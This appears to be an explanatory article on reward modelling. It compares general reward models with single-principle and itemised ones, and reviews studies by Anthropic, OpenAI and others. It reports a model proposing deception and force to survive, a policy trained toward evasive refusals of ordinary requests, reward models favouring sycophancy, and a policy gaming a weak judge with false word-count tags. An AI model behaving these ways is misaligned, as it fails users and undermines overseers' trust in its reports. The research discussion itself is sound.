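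*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits only the scalar head and chooses which biases to weaken for each new dataset. Across five reward models, average accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on a test where style is misleading. On a second such test, built from Chatbot Arena votes, it rose from 33% to only 51%, which is no better than chance. Policies trained with an edited model wrote less padding and were less sycophantic, at similar judged quality. That result is more convincing than a benchmark score because it comes from the policies' own responses.

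In Shinoda and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct beat GPT-4 Turbo's answers 47.5% of the time after training on labels from a 2-billion-parameter reward model. Adding a simple length penalty to the reward model lowered this to 40.2%, although it raised the length-adjusted win rate. Their method, which replaces the activity of fewer than 2% of the reward model's neurons with typical values, raised both rates and worked about as well as using labels from the 70-billion-parameter reward model INF. But it barely changed the accuracy of the reward model FsfairX when the better response was shorter, from 77.9% to 78.0%.

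A developer can also make the weights visible. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, into 329 separately scored items. They had language models rank responses using the constitution, and fitted weights for 89 of the items to those rankings. The fitted reward contained an incentive for sycophancy. Because this incentive was a visible weight, the team could replace it with a penalty. Models trained on the new reward responded much less to users' stated opinions, even on topics absent from training. In another test, with gender-biased labels, standard reward models largely copied the bias, while the itemised reward passed on much less of it.

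### What the mixture captures

An itemised reward can only include qualities that someone has thought to list. For example, Movva and colleagues' named features achieved 67% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over chance at predicting people's choices. Some of the remaining third is due to limits of the text embeddings they used, and some may be bias. The rest presumably includes judgements of quality that the descriptions didn't capture.

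Averaging can also correct mistakes in the labels. The reward model that Revel and colleagues studied disagreed with the human label on 26% of comparisons. On the pairs where it disagreed both before and after training on HH-RLHF, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label only 34% of the time. Many of those labels were probably errors or close calls, and the reward model had learned the general pattern instead of copying them.

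The main argument for a general reward model is that nobody can write down precisely what people want from a language model's outputs. People can still pick the kinder of two replies, and a general reward model can learn from those choices without a rule for kindness. The same reasoning is behind Christiano and colleagues' backflip experiment, and Manning's *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, applies it to language models.

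## What is a single-principle reward model, and how is one built?

A single-principle reward model scores how closely a response follows one stated principle, and nothing else about the response should affect the score. Unlike a general reward model, which is useful when nobody can state the criterion, it is for people who can state one and want a score for that criterion alone. Some people call it a "pure alignment model", an informal name with no agreed definition.

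Suppose the principle is honesty, and a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. One reply lists the plan's faults bluntly, another lists the same faults kindly, and a third praises the plan. A general reward model will probably give the kind reply the highest score, and may score the flattering reply above the blunt one. An honesty model should give the blunt and kind replies the same score and the flattering reply a lower one. If a general reward model is roughly a weighted sum of many qualities, a perfect single-principle model gives every quality but one a weight of zero.

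### A definition and a test

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, provide the notation for a formal version. For a principle $c$, a prompt $x$ and two responses, they define a principle-specific preference function:

$$\mathrm{Pref}_c(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y_1 \text{ adheres better to } c\\ 0 & \text{if neither adheres better}\\ -1 & \text{if } y_0 \text{ adheres better}\end{cases}$$

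The values come from an oracle, an imagined judge that makes no mistakes about the principle. Buyl and colleagues use these functions to study how annotators balance many principles, but the same functions give a target for a reward model $r_c$ that scores only one:

$$\mathrm{Pref}_c = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; r_c(x,y_1) > r_c(x,y_0), \qquad \mathrm{Pref}_c = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; r_c(x,y_1) = r_c(x,y_0)$$

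Both conditions compare responses to the same prompt, because Bradley-Terry scores can include an arbitrary offset for each prompt.

A purity test checks both conditions. For an honesty model, the tester makes a response more or less honest, changing as little else as possible, and checks that the score rises or falls accordingly. The tester also changes the length, tone or formatting without changing the honesty, and checks that the score stays the same. Fein and colleagues' experiment with hedged answers is an example of the second check. A hedge doesn't make an answer less correct, so a pure correctness model would ignore it.

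A single-principle reward model can pass the test even if its score correlates with some other quality. If honest answers are longer on average because they include caveats, a pure honesty model's scores will rise with length. The model is impure only if length still affects the score among equally honest answers.

Standard training does little to make equally honest replies score the same. The Bradley-Terry loss requires a winner, so developers usually discard ties, which leaves no examples of replies that should have equal scores. A developer could instead keep the ties and count each as half a win for either side. With a score gap of $d$, the loss on a tie is then $-\tfrac12\ln\sigma(d)-\tfrac12\ln\sigma(-d)$, which is lowest when $d$ is zero.

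### One principle can still be broad

A single principle can cover a wide range of behavior. Anthropic has trained a reward model on a principle very close to "do what's best for humanity", which applies to almost everything a language model might write. An annotator applying it has to weigh honesty against kindness and caution against usefulness, much like an annotator giving an overall preference. A list of 50 formatting rules covers very little by comparison, even though it contains many more principles.

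The purity test also gets weaker as the principle gets broader. If the principle is "avoid jargon", a score that rises with friendliness is plainly wrong. With a principle about what is good for humanity, it's hard to show that a change in the score was a mistake, because almost any change to a response could matter slightly to humanity.

Some principles are broader than they sound. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out that even helpfulness breaks down into correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Buyl and colleagues give a much narrower example, "maximise output length", which anyone can check by counting characters. They argue that "don't help with illegal activity" also leaves an annotator less discretion than asking which response is safer. Even a single criterion leaves some discretion, since people can disagree about whether a reply is cruel. Buyl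 and colleagues use GPT-4o as the oracle in their experiments, so their results depend on how it interprets each principle.

Gaebler and colleagues turned Claude's constitution into separately scored items, each covering one behaviour, with a higher score always meaning more of it. They scored excessively harsh feedback and excessively soft feedback separately because the best point on a single scale from harsh to soft would be in the middle. They left out deliberate underperformance because a grader can't detect it in one response without knowing what the model is capable of. A reward model that sees only that response couldn't score it either.

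### Labels from people

The oldest way to build a single-principle reward model is to have people compare responses on one criterion. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected Anthropic's HH-RLHF data this way for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for help with a task and chose the more helpful and honest of two responses at each turn. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into causing harm and chose the more harmful response. This produced about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and about 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. Bai and colleagues mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that a large and varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one.

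Reward models trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance on test comparisons for the other. The helpfulness model, for example, usually gave the more harmful response the higher score. A pure helpfulness model should do this when someone asks for help planning a bank robbery, because the better plan is both more helpful and more harmful. Reward models trained on a mixture of the data learned both criteria, and larger ones did better on both. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) made use of the separate data by starting from assistants trained on helpfulness comparisons alone, then training them to be harmless as well.

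The helpfulness labels didn't measure helpfulness alone. The crowdworkers were told that lying isn't helpful, but they did little fact-checking and often preferred responses with web links that didn't work, so they were partly rewarding the appearance of honesty. Bai and colleagues also tested their reward models, trained on both kinds of data, on two answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. One was an admission of not knowing, and the other was a polished account with the wrong number of electors. The reward models gave the polished answer a much higher score.

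The harmlessness labels had a different weakness. They came from conversations in which someone was trying to elicit harmful answers, so they included few, if any, comparisons between two answers to an innocent request. The reward model could therefore reduce its loss by rewarding refusals in general, without learning which requests should be refused.

Labelling the same pairs for several criteria avoids this mismatch between prompts. The PKU-SafeRLHF dataset has separate labels for overall preference, helpfulness and safety. To measure how much these differ, Buyl and colleagues used each set of labels to rank 21 principles by how often the labels agreed with each principle when it conflicted with another. The helpfulness ranking ordered 25.6% of the pairs of principles differently from the overall preference ranking, and the safety ranking ordered 32.1% differently. So people judge differently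 when the question names one criterion, but their labels are still noisy. When at least one of the 21 principles favoured one response and none favoured the other, the safety labels picked the other response 14% of the time and the helpfulness labels did so 20% of the time.

Annotators can also answer much narrower questions. Coyne describes a 2022 project at DeepMind that asked annotators whether a response broke a particular rule, such as one against giving financial advice.

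### Labels from an AI model

A language model can do the labelling instead. Given a prompt, two responses and a written principle, it picks the response that fits the principle better. The developer then trains a reward model on these labels with the standard Bradley-Terry loss. This costs far less than human annotation, and the developer can revise the principle and relabel the whole dataset without hiring anyone. Rule-based rewards use a related method, in which a language model checks each response against short, specific rules.

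Anthropic's constitutional method, which made AI feedback well known, normally produces a reward model that combines many principles. The labelling model judges each comparison by one principle drawn from the constitution, so the reward model learns an average over all of them. To get a score for a single principle, a developer has to use the same principle for every comparison.

Even then, the written principle doesn't fully determine the labels. Coyne observes that developers choose the wording, but the labelling model interprets it using what it learned in pretraining. Its interpretation may reflect careful moral reasoning, common opinion or a mixture of the two. Human annotators also bring their own interpretations, but their quirks can partly cancel out because there are many annotators. When one model labels every pair, its quirks affect the whole dataset.

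### The principle as an input

Both methods require new labels and a new reward model for each principle. A developer can avoid this by training one model on many principles and including the relevant principle, written out in words, in the input each time the model scores a response. The score is a function $r(c,x,y)$ of the principle $c$, the prompt $x$ and the response $y$. Keeping $c$ fixed turns the model into a single-principle reward model.

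Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, wrote 200 principles about the content, structure, tone, logic and style of responses. They trained on 150 and kept 50 for testing. Several language models wrote responses that tried to follow a given principle, and four leading models scored and ranked the responses. An algorithm then looked for the longest ranking that enough of the four models supported. This produced about 4,000 training examples, equivalent to 173,000 comparisons. People checked the test rankings but not the training data.

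The reward model started as Qwen3-8B, an open language model from Alibaba. Yu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train it to reason about the principle, then score and rank all the responses to a prompt. The reward it received in training depended mostly on agreement with the judges. Ranking two responses in the opposite order from the judges lowered the reward more if the judges had scored them far apart.

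On the 50 unseen principles, RewardAnything ordered 81.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 71.3% for Qwen3-8B before this training. GPT-4.1 got 82.5%, but it was one of the four judges used to make the answer key. A version of RewardAnything trained and tested without principles got 67.4%. More than half of the full model's improvement over chance was therefore possible without the principle, presumably because some responses were better than others regardless of it. A version trained to imitate the judges' answers, instead of by reinforcement learning, got 62.3%, which is lower than the original Qwen3-8B.

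The 50 test principles were new to the model, but they came from the same list as the training principles. Yu and colleagues also tried a principle unlike the other 200: refuse harmful requests, rarely refuse safe ones, and refuse gently while suggesting an alternative. They trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 prompts with RewardAnything as the only source of reward. The trained policy refused slightly fewer safe requests, still refused most unsafe ones and did so more constructively. This is encouraging evidence that the method can follow new instructions. It is weaker evidence about purity, because the "principle" was several goals in order of priority, more like a short constitution.

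*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) took its principles from human feedback. More than 7,000 annotators had written short comments on individual responses for an NVIDIA dataset. A language model turned the comments into principles with yes-or-no verdicts, such as "includes inline comments: no", and quoted the words that supported each verdict. The team removed "helpfulness" because it stood for overall quality. They kept a principle only if all three annotators of a response had raised something similar, which cut 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. After merging the three annotators' versions, they had about 33,000 examples covering 1,414 different principles. Three volunteers checked a sample, and their majority verdict matched the extracted one 88.9% of the time.

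The reward model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, reads the prompt, response and principle and predicts one token, Yes or No. Its score is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

$$r(c,x,y) = \ln P(\text{Yes}\mid c,x,y) - \ln P(\text{No}\mid c,x,y)$$

If the model gives Yes a probability of 0.9 and No a probability of 0.1, the score is 2.2. A score of zero means that Yes and No are equally likely, whereas zero has no such meaning in a Bradley-Terry model. The yes-or-no labels also help with ties. If a long answer and a short one both satisfy the principle, both are labeled Yes, and training raises both scores instead of pushing them apart.

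To test whether reward models follow principles, Wang and colleagues built PrincipleBench. It has 487 pairs of responses in which three annotators all agreed that one response met a criterion and the other didn't. The table compares their model with RewardAnything and with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on the same prompts and responses but without principles.

| Criterion | RLBFF | Bradley-Terry | RewardAnything |
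|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 90.6% | 84.4% | 78.1% |
| Accuracy | 89.4% | 91.5% | 61.7% |
| Relevance | 94.9% | 89.8% | 62.7% |
| No repetition | 100% | 89.7% | 82.1% |
| Right language | 87.5% | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Essential information | 92.1% | 88.8% | 80.9% |
| Meets all requirements | 90.0% | 90.7% | 75.3% |
| Overall | 91.6% | 89.5% | 73.5% |

On PrincipleBench, the Bradley-Terry model does almost as well as the RLBFF model without being given the criterion, and slightly better on accuracy. A response that repeats itself or leaves out essential information is usually worse overall, so a general reward model can pick the right one without knowing the criterion. A high score on PrincipleBench is therefore weak evidence of purity. It is also weak evidence of how well the RLBFF model handles unseen principles, because clarity, accuracy and relevance are the most common themes in its training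 data.

RewardAnything's scores are low partly because it reads the responses together and had to choose correctly in both orders. But Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning version of their own model, which scores one response at a time, and it got only 83.8%. They suspect that reasoning models give too much weight to correctness because their earlier training on mathematics and code rewarded little else. If so, the principle in the prompt doesn't fully replace correctness as the model's criterion.

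Training on many principles doesn't seem to hurt a developer who needs only one. When Wang and colleagues had their model score every response for "accuracy of information", it got 81.9% on RM-Bench, which includes pairs with a plain correct answer and a polished wrong one. A model trained only on yes-or-no labels for helpfulness got 79.9%. On JudgeBench, another test of correctness, the first model got 70.9% and the second got 71.4%. The comparison isn't clean because the two models were scoring different things.

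### What else gets into the score

Written principles don't keep other considerations out of the labels. Claude's constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but Gaebler and colleagues' fitted reward gave sycophancy a positive weight when Gemma ranked the responses. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model. All three models had the same text, so the constitution alone can't explain the difference. Each model also wrote many of its own candidate responses and graded them on the individual items, so the difference could have come from the writing, grading or ranking.

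The team then refitted the weights with sign constraints, so that desirable behaviours could not have negative weights and undesirable ones could not have positive weights. This rules out a direct reward for sycophancy, and the team's other analyses gave much the same results. But if the rankings favour sycophancy, its weight will probably settle at zero rather than below it, so a developer who wants to discourage it has to add a penalty by hand. Sycophancy could also still earn points through a permitted quality that often accompanies it, such as warmth.

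Limiting what the reward model can measure may work better. In the team's experiment with gender-biased labels, one item recorded whether a response treated men and women differently, but none recorded which group benefited. The reward model therefore had no direct way to learn a preference for stereotypes. It resisted the bias about equally well with and without sign constraints, so the protection seems to have come from the choice of items.

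A principle can be difficult to measure directly. Gaebler and colleagues' first item for sycophancy checked for signs such as praise, which good work also deserves. In the revised version, the grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a fresh response from the same model and checks whether the assessment has changed. An ordinary reward model is given only one prompt and one response, so it can't make this comparison and has to rely on surface signs.

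Another problem is that principles usually agree. In roughly 80–85% of the pairs in Buyl and colleagues' two datasets, none of the 21 principles conflicted. When two principles favour the same response, a label for one is also a label for the other. If the principle is "avoid racism" and the racist response is also the ruder one in most training pairs, a reward model can get a low loss by scoring rudeness. To teach it the difference, a developer needs pairs in which the polite response is racist and the rude one isn't. Few of these will occur by chance, so the developer may have to write them.

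### Should annotation be split by criterion?

Coyne argues that developers should split annotation into separate dimensions, each with its own annotators and procedures. His argument depends on the role of annotators, who may extend the designers' own judgement, supply evidence, or exercise authority as representatives of the public.

These roles need different annotators. To check whether a medicine dose is correct, developers want annotators who know the subject, and they can treat disagreement as error. When annotators judge whether a song lyric is offensive, developers want a representative sample, and the share of people who object is part of the answer. A company can reasonably decide for itself how cheerful its assistant should sound, and hire annotators who share its taste. Coyne thinks a representative group should have real authority over whether an assistant takes sides in a political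 controversy.

A single procedure can't meet all these needs. Removing annotators who disagree with the designers makes sense when they are judging tone, but it would ruin a survey of what people find offensive. Instructions can also leave the annotators' role unclear. OpenAI told InstructGPT's contractors to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne says this left them to guess whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views.

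He accepts that separate procedures take more resources, and that someone must still decide how much each criterion counts when they conflict. He replies that a general reward model also has to weigh the criteria, but does so implicitly. That seems right, but it doesn't address the objection that criteria interact.

Gaebler and colleagues changed individual reward weights and retrained their policies. Changing the weight on political lean had little effect on harmfulness. But increasing the weight on four helpfulness items made responses both more helpful and more harmful on prompts chosen because helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. Increasing the helpfulness weights also made some policies' answers more liberal, especially Gemma's when the reward strongly favoured conservative arguments.

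Annotators can still measure each quality separately despite side effects like these. The value of one quality can depend on another, though, and this is a bigger difficulty. Detail improves an answer about baking bread but makes an answer about producing nerve gas worse. Suppose annotators score detail and danger perfectly, and a developer adds the two scores with fixed weights. The sum gives the nerve gas answer the same credit for detail as the bread answer, so it ranks a vague nerve gas answer above a detailed one only if the extra detail increases the penalty for danger more than it increases the credit. Comparisons of whole responses can capture this interaction, which is a good reason to keep collecting some alongside labels for single criteria.

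## What happens when a model is trained on one principle alone?

A policy trained on one principle alone can follow it well and still become a poor assistant, because the reward gives no credit for anything else. Anthropic saw this in 2023 when it trained a language model on the principle of doing what's best for humanity. The model stopped expressing interest in power or survival, but with further training it began to avoid questions. OpenAI had more success with a single principle in 2025. It kept the usual reward for the model's answer, but also had the model write a report on that answer and rewarded the report only for honesty.

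### From a written principle to a reward model

Human feedback usually stops a model from insulting people or giving criminal advice, but it can miss subtler problems. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a model trained only for helpfulness. When asked what it would do if other people might take away something essential to its survival, the model suggested secrecy, deception and, if necessary, force. The researchers didn't claim that the model wanted to survive, but they cared about such statements because developers may let a model's written reasoning guide real actions, or use the model to oversee other models.

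Their recipe for discouraging a trait has five steps:

1. Write a large number of questions that test for the trait, by hand or with a language model. One example is "How do you think you could become more powerful?"
2. Have a language model write two responses to each question.
3. Show both responses and a written principle to another language model, the feedback model, and record the probability it gives to each response being the better one.
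4. Train a reward model on these probabilities.
5. Train a policy against the reward model with reinforcement learning.

The feedback model was a pretrained model with 175 billion parameters and no fine-tuning, and its prompt included a few worked examples before each question. Its probabilities carry more information than a choice of winner, because they work like a split vote among annotators. A probability of 0.8 trains the reward model to score the two responses 1.39 points apart, and a probability of 0.5 trains it to score them equally, which partly solves the problem of ties.

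Kundu and colleagues first built a trait reward model that covered five traits: stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication; risk-seeking; and insistence on having an identity of one's own. For each trait, they used nearly 20,000 questions and wrote four versions of the principle. They picked one version at random for each comparison, because earlier work at Anthropic had found that varying the principle made reward models more robust. Some versions seem to conflict. For self-identity, one favoured the response with "greater belief in the continuity of identity", and another favoured the response that avoided implying a persistent identity.

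The second reward model, called "good for humanity", was trained using nine wordings of one idea instead of the trait principles. In the first wording, the feedback model is asked which response someone who "deeply loves humanity" would prefer. To cover more than the original five traits, the team had a language model propose more traits and write 97,706 questions about them. The feedback model then labelled one pair of responses to each question, without any human comparisons.

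The nine wordings of the principle are narrower than "do what's best for humanity" suggests. Four are about which response involves less threat, risk or harm to humanity, and three are about whether the AI system puts humanity's good ahead of its own interests or desires. Only two refer generally to what someone who cares about people would prefer. The questions, such as "Would you describe yourself as ambitious?", were also designed to test for AI traits rather than to collect ordinary requests for help. As a result, the reward model was trained on plenty of evidence about which answers sound unthreatening, but very little about which are useful.

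### What the reward models learned

Kundu and colleagues tested the reward models on nine datasets of about 1,000 questions each. Most questions ask whether the AI would make a particular statement, such as one expressing a wish to shape the world's politics to suit its own goals. The reward model scores "yes" and "no" as answers, and its accuracy is how often it scores the harmless answer higher. Guessing would get about 50% on most of the datasets.

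The trait reward model did much better than two reward models trained on human comparisons, one for helpfulness alone and the other for helpfulness and harmlessness. It also did reasonably well on traits it wasn't trained on, including narcissism and psychopathy. The good-for-humanity model nearly matched the trait model on some of the nine datasets, but was weakest on self-identity, where it scored the harmless answer higher only about 60% of the time.

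Kundu and colleagues suggest that self-identity is less obviously connected to the good of humanity. This seems right, and it limits what a broad principle can do, because the feedback model can only enforce what it can work out from the principle. If a developer wants an AI system not to insist on its own identity, for reasons that have little to do with human welfare, the developer has to say so. It's also unclear whether 60% should count as a failure, since the feedback model may have applied the principle correctly and found that many of these answers made no difference to humanity.

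To isolate the effect of the principle, the team trained another good-for-humanity model on the same questions and responses as the trait model, so that only the principles behind the labels differed. The trait model did slightly better on average, so for these traits the specific principles were a small improvement over the general one.

Model size mattered more, with performance jumping between 52 and 175 billion parameters when the team trained reward models of 6.4, 13, 22, 52 and 175 billion on the same data. The 52-billion-parameter trait model recognised stated desires for survival and power fairly well but lagged on most other traits. The good-for-humanity principles seemed to work only at 175 billion. The same large feedback model labelled the training data for all the reward models, so the smaller ones failed to learn distinctions that were already in their data. The jump was measured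 on Anthropic's 2023 models and is weak evidence about newer ones. Two years later, RewardAnything, with 8 billion parameters, followed unfamiliar written principles.

Larger models were worse at writing the responses for the feedback model to compare. Reward models trained on responses from a 6.4-billion-parameter model consistently outperformed those trained on responses from models with 22 or 175 billion parameters. Kundu and colleagues tentatively suggest that a small model's two responses differ more in meaning, while a large model's may make the same point in different words, which leaves the feedback model to judge their phrasing. Sampling the large model's responses more randomly didn't help, perhaps because this varied the wording more than the ideas. If this explanation is right, a reward model will measure only the quality its principle describes if the response pairs differ in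 that quality, the principle is clear, and the feedback model is capable.

The general principle carried over to new kinds of harm better than the five specific ones did. Both kinds of model were tested on 500 pairs of responses for which four crowdworkers had agreed on the less harmful one. The largest good-for-humanity model beat the reward model trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, even though its own training hadn't targeted insults, crime or other conventional harms. The trait models got worse at this test as they got larger, although they got better at recognising the five traits.

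### Three policies from one starting point

Good scores on fixed pairs don't guarantee a good policy, so Kundu and colleagues trained three policies and compared them. All three started from the same 175-billion-parameter model, already trained for 250 steps of reinforcement learning for helpfulness. They trained each policy for 500 more steps on the same mix of prompts, of which half were requests for help, a quarter were attempts to provoke harmful answers, and a quarter tested for AI traits.

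The three policies differed only in their reward models. The first trained against the good-for-humanity model alone. For the second, the team trained a reward model on the good-for-humanity data plus 97,706 human comparisons about helpfulness. The third used Anthropic's standard constitutional method, which combined the same number of helpfulness comparisons with 97,706 AI-labelled comparisons about conventional harmlessness. Crowdworkers talked to the policies and chose between their responses, and a separate model predicted how harmful each policy's responses were.

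| Reward model's training data | Helpfulness, judged by crowdworkers | Harmlessness, judged by crowdworkers | Predicted harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good for humanity only | Fell throughout training | Equal to the standard policy at 250 steps, then worse | Lowest |
| Good for humanity and helpfulness | Equal to the standard policy | Nearly equal to the standard policy | In between |
| Standard constitutional method | Point of comparison | Point of comparison | Highest |

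The policy trained on the principle alone performed best after about 250 steps. When asked to choose between immortality and limitless power, the starting model picked immortality, partly because living forever would leave time to gain power. After 100 steps, the policy still picked immortality but warned that limitless power could be dangerous. After 250 steps, it said that it had no desires of its own and that such questions were best left to humans. With more training, the policy frequently opened its responses with "I am not designed to" or "I am not qualified to".

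The three policies also differed on the question about protecting something essential to survival. The standard policy suggested hiding it, making alliances and building its own power. The policy with helpfulness data answered that it wouldn't deceive or harm anyone to survive, and would work with people to decide what to do. The policy trained on the principle alone declined to advise and recommended consulting human experts.

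Kundu and colleagues attribute the evasiveness mainly to the missing helpfulness data. The choice of questions and principles suggests how it happened. The reward model had learned from pairs in which the better answer often disclaimed ambitions and opinions. Half of the policy's training prompts were requests for help, which those pairs did not include, so the reward model had to extrapolate and probably scored disclaimers well there too. The starting model's helpfulness limited the evasiveness at first, but nothing in the reward preserved that helpfulness.

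Anthropic had earlier seen the same evasiveness in models trained on human harmlessness labels. Caputo (2026) explains in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that models trained with Anthropic's constitutional method were less evasive and more often explained their objections. But replacing human labels with AI labels isn't enough by itself, because the good-for-humanity policy became evasive even though all its labels came from an AI model.

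The three runs weren't a perfectly controlled comparison, because the labels differed in strength as well as content. The standard method limited the feedback model's probabilities for harmlessness to between 40% and 60%, so no label corresponded to a score gap above 0.41 points. The good-for-humanity model used the probabilities without this limit. Stronger labels might have pushed the policy towards evasiveness faster, but the helpfulness data remain the best explanation. The version that included them used the strongest labels of all, a definite winner for each pair, and the policy trained on it stayed useful.

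Adding those comparisons to the training data is the simplest of several ways to combine a principle with helpfulness. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI also mixed their training data. They wrote realistic conversations that tested for honesty, openness to correction, fairness, concern for human welfare and similar traits, and added a small amount of this material to a mostly standard course of reinforcement learning. Their model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, including tests of deception and harmful advice, than a model with the same starting point and amount of computation. Training on health conversations alone also improved behaviour in other fields.

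The model trained on the mixture remained usable. Prompts asking for a harmful persona affected it less than they affected the comparison model, while prompts asking for more helpful health advice worked equally well on both. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained on several traits at once and always included the standard data, so they didn't test what one trait would do alone. But their result suggests that a principle can have broad effects without dominating the training.

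### Why two measures of harmlessness disagreed

By the end of training, the policy trained on the principle alone was the least harmless of the three according to crowdworkers, but the most harmless according to the model that predicted harmfulness. The two measures score evasive answers differently.

Anthropic told the crowdworkers that if both responses were harmless, they should mark down an evasive one. Suppose someone asks how to get back at a noisy neighbour. One policy replies that it isn't qualified to discuss personal disputes, and another suggests a calm conversation and explains how to make a formal complaint. Neither response is harmful, so the crowdworker chooses the second. Over many comparisons, the evasive policy gets a low harmlessness rating even though none of its responses were harmful.

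For the other measure, Anthropic trained a language model to predict harm ratings from earlier conversations. In those conversations, people had tried to provoke a model and rated their own success from 0 (no harm) to 4 (a lot of harm). Evasive and thoughtful replies to a hostile prompt both get ratings near 0. By this measure, all three policies became less harmful during training.

The second measure is purer by the previous section's standard because usefulness doesn't affect it, but the policy that people found least useful scored best on it. A model that never says anything of substance can get a perfect score for harmlessness, so the instruction about evasiveness deliberately brought some helpfulness into the crowdworkers' judgements.

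Evasiveness also makes the evidence about AI traits harder to interpret. Both good-for-humanity policies expressed much less desire for power and self-preservation on 65 questions that the helpfulness-trained model had repeatedly answered badly. The trait reward model judged this test, but it came from the same recipe and may share some of the same weaknesses. On another set of tests, the policies had to say whether they would make various statements about politics, ethics, religion and their own goals. They answered "no" to nearly everything. In longer answers about a statement in favour of welcoming immigrants, for example, both declined to express an opinion. A "no" could therefore mean that a policy rejected the statement or that it wouldn't discuss the subject, so Kundu and colleagues conclude that this format isn't much use for evaluating them.

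### Who decides what is good for humanity?

Kundu and colleagues call it a "potentially huge" problem that their principle leaves the meaning of "good for humanity" to an AI model's interpretation. They expect this interpretation to depend on culture, language and period, and to come in some complex way from the pretraining text. Christian and colleagues later found that Gemma-based reward models favour love and Llama-based ones favour freedom, which makes the worry more concrete. A principle that mentions only humanity's good gives no guidance on how to trade love against freedom, so the base model's leaning is likely to determine the balance.

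Kundu and colleagues also couldn't say whether the principle would reduce discrimination or entrench it, since a model might favour some groups when it judges what is best for everyone. And a policy trained on one general principle could appear reliably harmless, then fail in situations nobody had predicted. A longer constitution has gaps too, but people can read it and argue about what is missing. The researchers found that detailed principles still gave finer control over particular harms, and concluded that both general and detailed principles were useful.

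Anthropic's published principles for Claude are much more detailed than a single sentence. The May 2023 constitution drew on sources as different as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and, as Caputo notes, Apple's terms of service. A long document still leaves a lot to interpretation, as Gaebler and colleagues' results on sycophancy showed, but it settles some questions that "do what's best for humanity" leaves open.

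### A second output with its own reward

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment that kept the general reward and applied the single principle to a separate output. A version of GPT-5 Thinking writes this output, called a confession, when a system message asks for one after its answer. The confession lists the instructions and objectives that the answer should have met, including unstated ones, assesses whether the answer met each of them, and describes any ambiguities or difficult judgement calls.

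The model's answer earns its usual reward for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, style and safety. A separate reward model scores the confession, and neither score affects the other. If the model cheated on a test, admitting it raises the confession's reward without lowering the answer's reward. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, OpenAI trained confessions 25% of the time, and in those cases the model still did the task but only the confession counted towards its training.

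OpenAI describes the confession's reward as being for honesty alone, but in practice the reward model checks whether the list of objectives is complete, whether the assessment is accurate, and whether the confession covers the uncertainties. Completeness is important because a model rewarded only for avoiding false statements could submit a blank report or say that it wasn't qualified to judge its own work, much as Anthropic's policy learned to avoid questions. The good-for-humanity principle had no such requirement.

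This is also why one principle was enough for the confession but not for Anthropic's assistant. The reader of a confession needs only a complete and accurate report. The assistant had to be useful to people with all sorts of requests, but its reward measured only whether its answers seemed good for humanity.

### Why honesty might be the easiest way to the reward

The reward model that grades the confession makes mistakes, so the policy could in principle learn to deceive it. OpenAI hypothesizes that telling the truth will usually be easier than deceiving the reward model. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* with the example of a hard programming task. If an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick that exploits the tests has a 50% chance, a policy trained to pass will learn the trick.

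Suppose a false denial in the confession would also fool its reward model half the time. To confess honestly, the policy only has to show how the trick worked, which is far easier than solving the original problem. If the reward model accepts this admission more than half the time, honesty gets the higher average reward. The reward model can make mistakes, as long as it accepts true admissions more often than false denials.

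The answer and the confession must be rewarded separately. Suppose the trick has already earned the answer a reward of 1, and an accepted confession earns another 1. If the judge accepts 90% of admissions and 50% of denials, admitting the trick earns an expected total of 1.9, compared with 1.5 for denying it. If the developers kept the same judge but took back the answer's reward whenever the model admitted the trick, an admission would earn 0.9 and a denial would still earn 1.5, so training would teach the model to lie.

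Checking a confession is also easier than searching for a fault. A reward model that examines a long program has to look for anything that might be wrong, but if the confession identifies the line that defeats the tests, the reward model only has to check that line. Barak and colleagues expect the effect to be strongest for serious and deliberate cheating, because the model then has the clearest evidence to present.

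OpenAI tested this with a judge it knew to be weak. In one task, the policy had to write a letter from a chef trying a new sport, with sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting. The policy learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences, even when the numbers were wrong, and the judge missed more and more of these failures as training continued. The same model also judged the policy's confessions, but those improved. By the end, the policy admitted nearly all of its failures to follow the word counts.

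The experiment had no matching run in which the policy was trained on the letters without a reward for confessions, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from that reward. A policy that practises a trick might get better at recognising it even without being trained to.

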